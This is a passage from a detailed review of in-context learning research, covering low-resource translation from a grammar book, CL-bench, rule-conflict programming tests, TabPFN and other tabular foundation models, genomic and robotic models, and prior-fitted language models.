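Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua, has very few speakers and almost no text online. Machine Translation from One Book, a 2023 benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues, tests how well a model translates between Kalamang and English using a 500-page grammar, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, with these materials in its prompt, translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

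*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) questioned this comparison. The benchmark had only 50 short, easy test sentences in each direction, and the person could have learned more Kalamang from them during the test. In Google's evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent, rated both the model's translations and their own.

A grammar book explains rules, such as how Kalamang marks the object of a verb, and illustrates them with translated sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the examples and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shared with a reference translation.

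| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but produced most of the gain. Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. It raised scores for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but by only 0.7 when the examples came with a word-by-word breakdown. A few well-chosen examples produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did.

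On their own, the explanations roughly doubled both scores, probably in part because they mention Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, scores closely followed the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Grammar could have contributed a little, but vocabulary seems to have mattered far more. The researchers also fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion weights on the book's sentence pairs for about an hour. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English.

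Aycock and colleagues then tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, Gemini had to pick the real Kalamang sentence over a copy with its words rearranged. Adding a list of the language's general features, such as its word order, to the examples improved accuracy by up to 3%. The same list gave the best result on labelling the parts of Kalamang words, but it beat the examples alone by only 0.7 points on a test of 447 words. The researchers concluded that models can use grammatical information in a suitable form, but gains this small are weak evidence for that.

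The translation test also gave the model little chance to apply the rules it had read. The researchers told it to put the translation on the first line and scored only that line, so it could not work through the grammar before answering. Reasoning models might make better use of the explanations, but newer results on the benchmark do not necessarily show whether they do. *SIEVE* (2026), for example, combines part of the grammar with word lists and about 375 sentence pairs, so a reader could not tell from a good score which part had helped.

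### Stated rules and invented worlds

A rule and a set of examples can contain the same information but require different work from the reader. In Kalamang, the ending "-at" marks the object of a verb. To apply this rule, a reader has to know what an object is, find it in a new sentence and attach the ending. To infer the rule from examples alone, a reader has to notice the ending and work out when it appears, but they can often translate a similar sentence without knowing the rule.

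One sentence of description can resolve ambiguities that remain after many examples, as Nguyen and colleagues showed for regression. But a description only helps a model that already understands its terms. Success with a rulebook therefore depends heavily on language and reasoning skills from pretraining, so it is weaker evidence that the model has an algorithm for fitting rules to data.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, built CL-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt and apply it. Its 500 contexts include the legal system of an invented country and the manual for a fictional drone service. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks about these contexts, with 31,607 yes-or-no checks for grading the answers. The prompts average 10,400 tokens.

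To keep the answers out of pretraining, the experts invented material, altered real material such as historical events or mathematical definitions, or chose specialised and very recent material that was unlikely to be common in training text. The third method is the weakest safeguard, because a model may have read the material anyway. In a control test without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks (*ContextGuard*, 2026).

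When given the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result among ten models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5.1, solved 18.1%. The ten models averaged 17.2%.

| Category | What the context contains | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 25.3% | 17.9% |
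| Rule system application | Rules of a game, a programming language or a technical standard | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, observations or a simulated environment | 18.1% | 11.7% |

The contexts in the first three categories state the knowledge or rules the model needs. In the fourth, the model has to find patterns in data or reason about a simulation. Dou and colleagues infer that discovering a rule is harder for models than applying a stated one, as one might expect from the work on input-output examples.

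The comparison is not clear-cut, partly because the fourth category has the longest prompts on average, and models generally solved fewer tasks as prompts grew longer. GPT-5.1 also solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its average in any category with stated rules. Results for stated rules varied widely. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, but most solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems.

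### What strict scoring hides

A CL-bench task counts as solved only if the answer passes every check, and the average task has 16.6 checks. If a model passes each of n checks independently with probability p, it solves the task with probability pⁿ. With 16 checks per task, a model with a 90% chance of passing each check would solve 19% of tasks, and one with a 95% chance would solve 44%.

On this calculation, GPT-5.1's solving rate of 23.7% corresponds to passing about 91% of the checks. The true figure may be much lower, because one misunderstanding can cause an answer to fail several checks. A model that learned most of every context could have the same solving rate as one that learned a quarter of the contexts perfectly and the rest badly.

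In one task, a user of the drone service asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the manual in its prompt, correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, the drone's number and the destination. The answer passed two of four grading checks and counted as a failure. That grade is a reasonable measure of usefulness, since nobody could safely use the plan, but the model had clearly learned something from the manual.

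Some failures also have little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting instruction, although many also had other faults. The benchmark's checks seem fair because the prompt usually contains what they require. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements and traced 95.5% of them to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements.

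Strict scoring also weakens the evidence from the control without contexts. A task counts as solved only if every check passes. If the checks were independent, a model that passed about three-quarters of them from general knowledge and the wording of the task would solve only about 0.9% of tasks with 16 checks. The control shows that GPT-5.1 needed the contexts to complete the tasks, but not that everything in the contexts was new to it.

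### Writing notes before answering

*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has language models make notes on CL-bench contexts before trying to use them, without changing the models' weights. One copy of a model writes practice tasks and checks based on the context, a second answers them, and a third marks the answers. Further copies study the second copy's failures, decide what it missed, and rewrite its notes. They also use the tasks it solved to make the next round harder. The models receive no correct answers or human feedback.

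The practice tasks can become so extreme that the notes fill up with advice about unusual cases. To prevent this, the researchers keep the hardest failed task and the easiest solved task from each round. They then test every version of the notes on these tasks and choose the one with the highest value of

(hard tasks solved + 1) ÷ (hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1) ÷ (easy tasks + 1)

For example, with five easy tasks and five hard ones, notes that lead to solutions for all five easy tasks and one hard task score 0.33. Notes that lead to solutions for four easy tasks and three hard ones score 0.56, so the method ranks them higher.

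The notes raised the share of tasks solved from 11.1% to 16.5% for GPT-4.1, from 18.2% to 21.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 21.1% to 25.8% for GPT-5.1. The notes came from the context, which the models also had in full when they answered, so the improvement must come from the extra processing. The models had evidently failed to use some of the information when they answered directly. Even with the notes, GPT-5.1 failed almost three-quarters of the tasks, and its score was only about two points above the 23.7% that Dou and colleagues had measured without notes.

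All these scores come from 2025 models, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores should not be taken as the current limit. On *CLBench-V*, a similar benchmark from July 2026 that includes images, the best of six recent models, including Qwen3.5-Plus and InternVL3.5, scored 0.28 overall. Its tasks are different, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Rules that contradict training

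A model can understand a new rule and still fall back on an old one, as GPT-4 often did when adding in base 9. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models the formal rules of a small C-like programming language and asked them to predict the final values of a program's variables.

In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that 2 + 2 gave 0. In another, they replaced the familiar symbols with ones from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, which were explained only by the rules in the prompt. The researchers first checked that the models could match the formal rules to descriptions in ordinary language. Most models scored close to 100%, so misreading the notation cannot explain most of the later errors.

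The rules came in two formats, one that divides a calculation into very small steps and one that uses larger steps. The table shows accuracy on human-written programs, which had a median length of 19 lines.

| Model | Usual symbols, larger steps | Invented symbols, larger steps | Swapped symbols, larger steps | Swapped symbols, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
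| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% | 79% |
| QwQ, 32 billion weights | 98% | 82% | 71% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, reasoning step by step | 75% | 56% | 3% | 2% |

Most models did better with invented symbols than with swapped ones, even though they had to get the meaning of every invented symbol from the prompt. Similarly, language models did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones.

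Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show that stated rules can almost completely override pretraining, at least in short programs. But the rules only renamed familiar operations, much as "foo" and "bar" rename familiar classes. QwQ's score fell from 71% to 7% when only the format of the rules changed, which suggests that some models' success depends on how the prompt presents a rule.

Longer programs were much harder. On machine-generated programs with a median of nearly 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual symbols and 26% to 39% with swapped ones. In another test, which used the short programs, the models had to list every rule they applied and every intermediate state. As in CL-bench, one mistake anywhere in the list counted as failure. Seven models scored zero, and the best score was 35%. Gemini did no worse on this test with swapped symbols than with the usual ones, so its low score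 was probably due more to the length of the answer than to the conflict between old and new rules.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a long answer by asking models only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. When "*" and "/" swap meanings, for instance, 5 * 0 becomes a division by zero and causes an error, while 5 / 0 becomes a valid multiplication. Open models designed for coding still did especially badly when the symbols changed, so long answers cannot be the only cause of such failures. The study did not include closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had handled swapped symbols well in short programs.

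## Can a pretrained learner beat algorithms designed by hand?

Language models acquire their ability to learn from examples as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers can also train a transformer for that ability alone and compare it with the best hand-designed learning algorithms. They have done this most thoroughly for tables, where the task is to predict one column from the others. For example, a hospital might have a table with a row for each past patient and columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient needed intensive care, and want to predict whether a new patient will need it.

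For about 20 years, the best methods for tabular data were gradient-boosted decision trees. These methods build a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and add up their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions. Pretrained transformers now outperform them on most small and medium-sized tables, though not on all kinds of data.

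### Training on invented datasets

The method comes from Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, who called the result a prior-fitted network. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random task from a prior that the researchers have chosen, such as a random linear function.
2. Use the task to generate a small dataset of inputs and labels.
3. Hide some of the labels and have the transformer predict them from the rest of the dataset.
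4. Adjust the weights to make the hidden labels more probable, then start again with a new task.

After the network has trained on millions of datasets, its weights stay fixed. A user then gives it a real dataset, which serves as the prompt, and a new input. The network returns a prediction in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. The order of the examples affects a language model's predictions, but it cannot affect this network's, because Müller and colleagues left out the signals that normally give a transformer each item's position in a sequence. Garg and colleagues later used much the same method with one family of functions at a time.

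The quantity that training minimises is

loss = average of −log q(y | x, D)

where D is the set of visible examples, x is the new input, y is its hidden label and q is the probability that the network gives to that label. To see what this rewards, take all the sampled datasets that happen to share the same D and x. Their hidden labels can differ, because different tasks can produce the same examples. The proportion with each label is p(y | x, D), which is the posterior predictive for the chosen prior. The average loss over this group is

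−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log (p(y) ÷ q(y))

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive for every dataset and every new input. A real network has limited size and training time, so it only approximates the posterior predictive.

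Coin tosses make a simple example. Suppose the researchers draw each coin's probability of heads evenly from 0 to 1, toss the coin five times and hide the last toss. Out of 60,000 coins, about 3,000 will start with heads, heads, tails, heads. About 2,000 of those will land heads on the hidden toss. Calculus gives the same proportion, with b as the coin's probability of heads:

∫ b × b³(1 − b) db ÷ ∫ b³(1 − b) db = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 4/6

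A network that outputs 4/6 after these tosses has an average loss of 0.637, using natural logarithms. If it outputs 3/4, the share of heads in the tosses, its loss is 0.654. Training therefore pushes its output towards 4/6, although nobody has programmed in Bayes' rule or how the coins vary.

The answer depends on the coins in the training data. If the researchers had drawn the probabilities only from 0.4 to 0.6, the best answer after the same four tosses would be 51%, and no number of heads in a row could raise it above 60%.

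Müller and colleagues tested their networks on Gaussian processes, a standard model of random smooth functions for which the exact posterior predictive is known. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and was over 200 times faster than either. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from predicting labels to estimating the hidden quantities behind them. The results were similar in quality to those of the usual, slower methods.

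The first test on real tables was small. Müller and colleagues simplified 20 public datasets to two equally common classes and gave each method 30 labelled rows at a time. A network trained on data from random neural networks had the best average rank of the eight methods. It took 13 seconds to run on all the datasets, while XGBoost took about 21 hours, mostly because it needed tuning for each one.

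### How TabPFN works

Some of the same researchers developed the idea into TabPFN, the best-known prior-fitted network. The first version, from 2022, could only classify, and only in tables with up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Its developers later wrote that these and other limitations ruled it out in most cases. A newer version brought the method wide attention in January 2025, when it appeared in *Nature*. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues) describes a network that also predicts numbers and handles missing values, categories and irrelevant columns.

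Each of its training tables comes from a random causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a small graph, A might influence B and C, which both influence D. The program feeds random noise into A and computes the other values by following the arrows. Each arrow stands for a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, with some noise added. The program picks some points as columns and another as the label. If it picks A and B as columns and D as the label, C is a hidden cause of D, which is common in real data. The program repeats the calculation with fresh noise to produce more rows. It may also distort columns, round their values or delete some entries. One training run uses about 100 million such tables, none of which contain real data.

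The transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each cell of a table. In every layer, each cell first attends to the other cells in its row, so the model can relate a patient's age to their blood pressure. It then attends to the cells in its column, so the model can compare that patient with others. The rows to be predicted can draw on the labelled rows but not on each other. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

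### The comparison with boosted trees

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The competitors, each tuned for up to four hours per dataset, included the main boosted-tree methods, random forests, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks. CatBoost was the strongest single competitor.

| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
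|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

These scores make the differences between methods look larger than they are. On each dataset, the best result counts as 1 and the worst as 0, even if all the methods were nearly equally accurate. The table therefore shows that TabPFN was usually near the top, but not how many more cases it got right than the other methods.

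The difference in speed is easier to interpret. With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to learn a classification dataset and predict its labels, and it beat every competitor that had four hours. It also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes many methods and combines their predictions. AutoGluon scored 0.914 on classification after up to four hours. On regression, TabPFN needed about five minutes of tuning and combining its own variants to beat AutoGluon. TabPFN ran on a graphics card, but the other methods would not have benefited from one. These times exclude the two weeks of pretraining, which is reasonable because the developers pretrain the model only once for all later datasets.

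TabPFN also matched the next best method while using only half the training rows, as one would expect from a good prior. Hollmann and colleagues recommended other methods, such as CatBoost, for larger datasets and for regression problems with many abrupt jumps.

### Later versions and rivals

Hollmann and two others founded Prior Labs, a company that has developed TabPFN further. The company's technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the limits of each version.

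| Version | Released | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

These limits are not strict, and sources differ on them. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5, and a limit of only 200 columns for TabPFN-3 when the table has a million rows.

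Rivals are pretrained in the same basic way but on different data. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Google's TabFM learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and Amazon's Mitra learned from a mixture of causal models and collections of decision trees. Other developers pretrain on real tables.

The main public comparison is *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. At launch, neural networks and pretrained models for small data roughly matched or beat boosted trees. The gap has since grown. The table shows results from September 2026. Each tuned method in the table also combines the predictions of several tuned versions, which usually improves its results.

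| Method | Elo rating | Seconds to fit 1,000 rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| TabFM+ | 1823 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, four-hour limit | 1786 | 14.5 | 0.8 |
| TabFM | 1780 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1747 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 1474 | 2,951 | 12.0 |
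| LightGBM, tuned | 1404 | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1394 | 1,346 | 0.3 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1352 | 693 | 1.7 |

RealMLP is a conventional neural network that trains from scratch on each dataset. The Thinking version of TabPFN-3.5 uses extra computation for each prediction, through a method that Prior Labs keeps secret.

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one in a direct comparison. TabPFN-3.5's lead over tuned LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, implies that it should win about 93% of the time. The leading pretrained models differ by less than the uncertainty in their ratings, and their order depends on the measure. For example, TabFM+ beats the standard TabPFN-3.5 when methods are scored by how far their error is from the best result on each dataset. Prior Labs attributes this mainly to two datasets that nearly every strong method solves almost perfectly.

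The leaders also change quickly. Two weeks after TabPFN-3.5, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kumo Tabular as the new leader in balancing accuracy and cost. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's new model led all single models on TabArena after training on a wider mix of synthetic data.

### Large tables and shifted data

TabArena splits each dataset at random into training and test rows. Real predictions are often harder. For example, a bank has to predict next year's defaults from past ones, and a hospital may use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. Where the real task requires it, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from groups that do not appear in training.

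At least one of the three pretrained models tested clearly beat the conventional methods on half the datasets. Another 20% were ties, and the conventional methods won on the remaining 30%. Only two properties of a dataset reliably predicted that the pretrained models would do worse: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent from the training data. The pretrained models also did badly on datasets that required predicting the future, but mainly because 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows.

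These weaknesses have since shrunk. In Prior Labs' tests, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned conventional neural networks still did best on large tables, new groups and later periods. When Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on new groups and later periods.

For some grouped datasets in this comparison, BeyondArena normally deletes the column that shows which group a row belongs to, but Prior Labs let its own models see it. This difference is partly defensible, because the benchmark's earlier tests had found that skipping such preparation helped TabPFN-2.6 but made results worse on average across the methods, and a practitioner would choose whichever treatment suits the method. Still, some of the reported improvement may come from the extra column and not from better learning.

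Studies in particular fields also give mixed results. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that pretrained models were the most accurate family, though tuned neural networks and trees were very competitive. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease but worse on two sets of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports parity between the two approaches. A hospital therefore could not assume from TabArena that a pretrained model would serve it best.

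### The cost of each prediction

Boosted trees are slow to tune, but they predict quickly. Once trained, they no longer need the training table, whereas a prior-fitted network has to use the training rows, or a stored summary of them, for every prediction. With 10,000 training rows and ten columns, the 2025 version of TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, and CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a medical study but could make TabPFN too slow to check millions of card payments.

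Newer versions process the training rows once and reuse the result. On TabArena, TabPFN-3.5 predicted 1,000 rows in 0.44 seconds, faster than the tuned combinations of LightGBM or XGBoost models. But a single tuned CatBoost model took only 0.04 seconds and was nearly as accurate as the tuned combination. The computation that pretrained models need also rises steeply on very large tables. Above about 128,000 training rows, doubling the rows roughly quadruples TabPFN-3.5's computation.

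Which method takes less computing time therefore depends on how many predictions a user needs from each table. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), TabPFN made its predictions in a fraction of the time it took to tune and fit XGBoost. This saves a lot of time for a scientist who analyses a new table every week, but little for a company that trains one model and uses it all year. Ioannidis found that trees and tuned neural networks often did better when training resources or prediction time was limited.

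### Developers as judges

Most of the strongest results come from organisations with a product to promote. TabPFN's developers produced the 2025 comparison, and the September 2026 ratings come from Prior Labs' report. TabArena is not fully independent either. *Beyond IID* names TabArena's four maintainers, three of whom are listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5. The fourth is an author of two competitors, RealMLP and TabICLv2. In May 2026 the software company SAP announced that it planned to take over Prior Labs. According to the University of Freiburg, Prior Labs' software has been downloaded more than three million times.

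However, the benchmark's data and code are public, so competitors such as Google and Amazon can check the results and have reasons to do so. Some of the same maintainers produced BeyondArena, which publicised the weaknesses of their own models. Subtle choices can still favour a product. For the September comparison, Prior Labs removed some overhead from the software that runs the pretrained models and timed them again, but kept the older timings for trees. It published its reasons, and the change does not affect accuracy. The licence for TabPFN-3.5's weights allows academic research and internal evaluation, but a company needs a commercial agreement to benchmark the model against competitors for a purchasing decision.

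Evidence from people who did not build the models is therefore useful. In *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, Huang (2026) used TabFM to predict how companies' earnings would change in the following year. TabFM was more accurate than several tree-based methods and a language model fine-tuned for the task, although some of the tree-based methods were faster. The study covers only one task, but together with TabBioMed it supports the view that the advantage over trees does not depend on who runs the test.

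### A learned algorithm with a designed prior

Huang's study also bears on the debate about learning and lookup. When a language model predicts a company's earnings, the answer may have been in its pretraining data. TabFM could not have memorised the answer, because it was pretrained only on synthetic tables. The same is true of TabPFN when it predicts the properties of a material or the course of a disease. Its predictions can draw only on general expectations about tables and the examples it is given. Pretraining on prediction alone can therefore produce a learner that works on real problems it was not trained on and often beats the best algorithms people have written.

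Hollmann and colleagues present TabPFN as another example of Sutton's bitter lesson, with a learned procedure replacing learning algorithms designed by hand. The developers included missing values and irrelevant columns in the synthetic training data, and the network learned to handle them without hand-written rules.

However, people designed the data. They chose the causal graphs, the functions along the arrows, the noise and the range of table sizes to resemble the tables they expected users to have. Mathematically, even perfect training makes a prior-fitted network's predictions optimal only for the prior that these choices define. The same applies to a model's confidence in its predictions, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out about TabPFN.

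Progress during 2026 involved a good deal of human judgement. BeyondArena showed in June that pretrained models did badly on new groups of rows, and in September Prior Labs released a model whose synthetic data included more realistic grouped tables. The company also adjusted the data for very wide tables and for columns with many categories, and borrowed ideas from the prior behind TabICLv2. Choosing such changes by hand looks much like the work Sutton warned about.

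TabPFN-3.5 also had about four times as many weights as TabPFN-3. Its developers dropped several hand-designed steps for preparing the data and added new hand-designed ways of encoding each cell, such as by its rank within its column. TabPFN-3.5 gained 235 Elo points over its predecessor, but because all these changes came together, we cannot tell from the total how much came from scale and how much from design.

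Pretraining on real tables would leave fewer choices to the designers. TabDPT was pretrained this way, and its faster successor, TabDPT-Turbo, scored 1434 on TabArena, above tuned boosted trees but far below the leading models trained on synthetic data. The models differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of the two kinds of data. Real tables are also scarce compared with text, while a synthetic table takes almost no effort to make.

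Supporters of the bitter lesson can reply that a prior contains much less human knowledge than a specialised method does. One network with one set of weights can handle earnings, explosives and heart disease, and its developers did not need to understand any of these subjects. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) takes the idea further by writing images of handwritten digits as rows of a table, so that recognising a digit means filling in a missing entry. But boosted trees are also general, and people designed those too. The clearest difference is that people had to work out the trees' procedure for learning from data, whereas for TabPFN they described the kinds of data a learner would meet and computation found the procedure.

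## Does learning from context depend on human text?

TabPFN learns from its prompt without any training on text, but its developers trained it only on small learning problems. Language models had no such training, and researchers disagree about why they learn from demonstrations anyway. Human text may have special properties, such as parallel phrasing, that teach the skill. Alternatively, a large model might acquire it by predicting any long sequences that contain enough patterns. Models trained on other kinds of data can help decide between these explanations.

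### A model of DNA

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo2, a family of models that predict the next letter in a genome. The four possible letters, A, C, G and T, stand for chemical units called nucleotides. The three Evo2 models have 1, 7 and 40 billion weights, and the largest trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. The researchers compared them with five Qwen3 language models that have 0.6 to 14 billion weights and no instruction tuning. The largest model in each family took a similar amount of computation to train.

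In each task, a hidden rule turned one string of eight bits into another. The rule might flip every bit, shift the string to the right, or give all ones if the input contained more zeros than ones. The researchers made 100 rules from a library of 30 simple operations, using one or two in each.

Evo2 and Qwen3 then received the same tasks in different alphabets. For Evo2, two randomly chosen nucleotides stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the examples. If A is 0 and C is 1, an example of flipping every bit is ACACCCAA followed by CACAAACC. For Qwen3, random digits replaced the nucleotides, so the same example might be 72722277 followed by 27277722. The symbols changed from trial to trial, and no arrow separated the input from the output.

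An answer counted as correct only if all eight symbols were right, which a random guess would achieve once in 256 attempts. In both families, each doubling of the number of examples added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models scored above 40% and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%. Qwen3 improved steadily with size. Evo2 improved a lot between 1 and 7 billion weights but hardly at all between 7 and 40 billion.

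A model could get some answers right by repeating the most common output in the prompt, because a few of the rules give the same output whatever the input. With one example, Evo2 did far worse than this strategy. The 40-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed it with 16 or more examples, the 7-billion-parameter model with 32 or more, and the smallest model with 64 or more. The strategy did not improve with extra examples, so the models must have been learning how the output depends on the input.

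Scores on individual rules varied widely around the average. The largest models were almost perfect on rules that ignore the input, but only about 20% accurate on rules that depend on all eight bits. On rules that depend on four bits, Evo2 scored above 40% and Qwen3 below 20%.

Evo2's higher scores do not show that DNA is better training data than text. When the rule was to copy the input, the largest Evo2 model succeeded in five of eight trials and the largest Qwen3 model in one. But Breslow and colleagues note that Qwen3 copies strings easily when arrows and line breaks separate them. Qwen3's scores also rose sharply whenever the prompts used ordinary 0s and 1s, presumably because its training text included exercises with bits. Genomes are long strings of the same few letters, much like the prompts in this test.

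Breslow and colleagues conclude that in-context learning results from large-scale prediction of data rich in patterns, whatever the data represent. Their experiment rules out the view that only human language can produce it. Genomes also contain repeats and recurring motifs, so the experiment is weaker evidence against explanations based on the statistics of the data, such as the bursts and rare items that mattered in small experiments. The researchers accept that language and DNA may share the properties responsible.

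### Video and robots

The evidence from video is less clear. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that the video generator Veo 3 could do many visual tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do, such as outlining objects and solving mazes. It was given no examples, so this shows a wide range of skills but not learning from a prompt. *Video In-Context Learning* comes closer to showing that. Its transformers were trained on video and, given a demonstration clip, could imitate the clip's action in a new scene.

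Such tests can be easier than they look. Breslow and colleagues criticise an earlier claim of in-context learning in vision because the prompts were long runs of consecutive frames, so the model only had to continue the video. More recent video models also have trouble using context. In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), leading models succeeded less than 10% of the time on the first turn of a task that involved responding to user feedback, and failed completely on the second.

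In August 2026 two companies reported robots that could attempt a task after a single demonstration. One of them, Generalist AI, reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The company had pretrained the model on recordings of physical work but not trained it to follow demonstrations. The model also takes language as input, so this is not a clean test of learning without text.

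Observers doubt that the robot learned much from so short a clip. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, points out that a few seconds cannot teach a robot how to grasp and control an object, only which of its abilities to use. Generalist AI itself compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The same distinction exists in language models, between task learning and task recognition.

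Skild AI's *Introducing S1* makes a stronger claim about tasks absent from the training data. On these tasks, a model prompted with a video completed 66% of the steps, while a version prompted with language completed 9%. People stepped in after failures so that the researchers could grade every step. But Skild AI trained the model specifically to follow demonstrations, so the result does not show that prediction alone produces in-context learning. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, observes that the ability does not seem to arise naturally in robots and often needs this kind of training.

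### Learning a language from the prompt alone

DNA models show that some in-context learning can arise without text, but they were tested on short artificial rules. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) asked whether a network that had never seen human language could learn to predict it from a prompt. They extended the method behind prior-fitted networks from tables to sequences to create the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM).

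A child becomes fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, while a modern language model trains on tens of trillions. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich attribute this difference to the child's inborn expectations about what a language can be. Motivated by the difference, they tried to give a network similar expectations by training it on a very wide range of artificial "languages".

These languages have no words, grammar or meaning. Each one is a small random machine that produces a stream of bytes:

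1. The machine has 8 to 32 nodes, each of which holds a number between −1 and 1.
2. At each step, a node reads the numbers held by two to eight nodes, combines them using a randomly chosen function, such as a polynomial or a decision tree, and usually adds a little noise.
3. The first eight nodes each supply one bit, depending on whether their number is above or below zero. Together the eight bits make one byte, which has 256 possible values.

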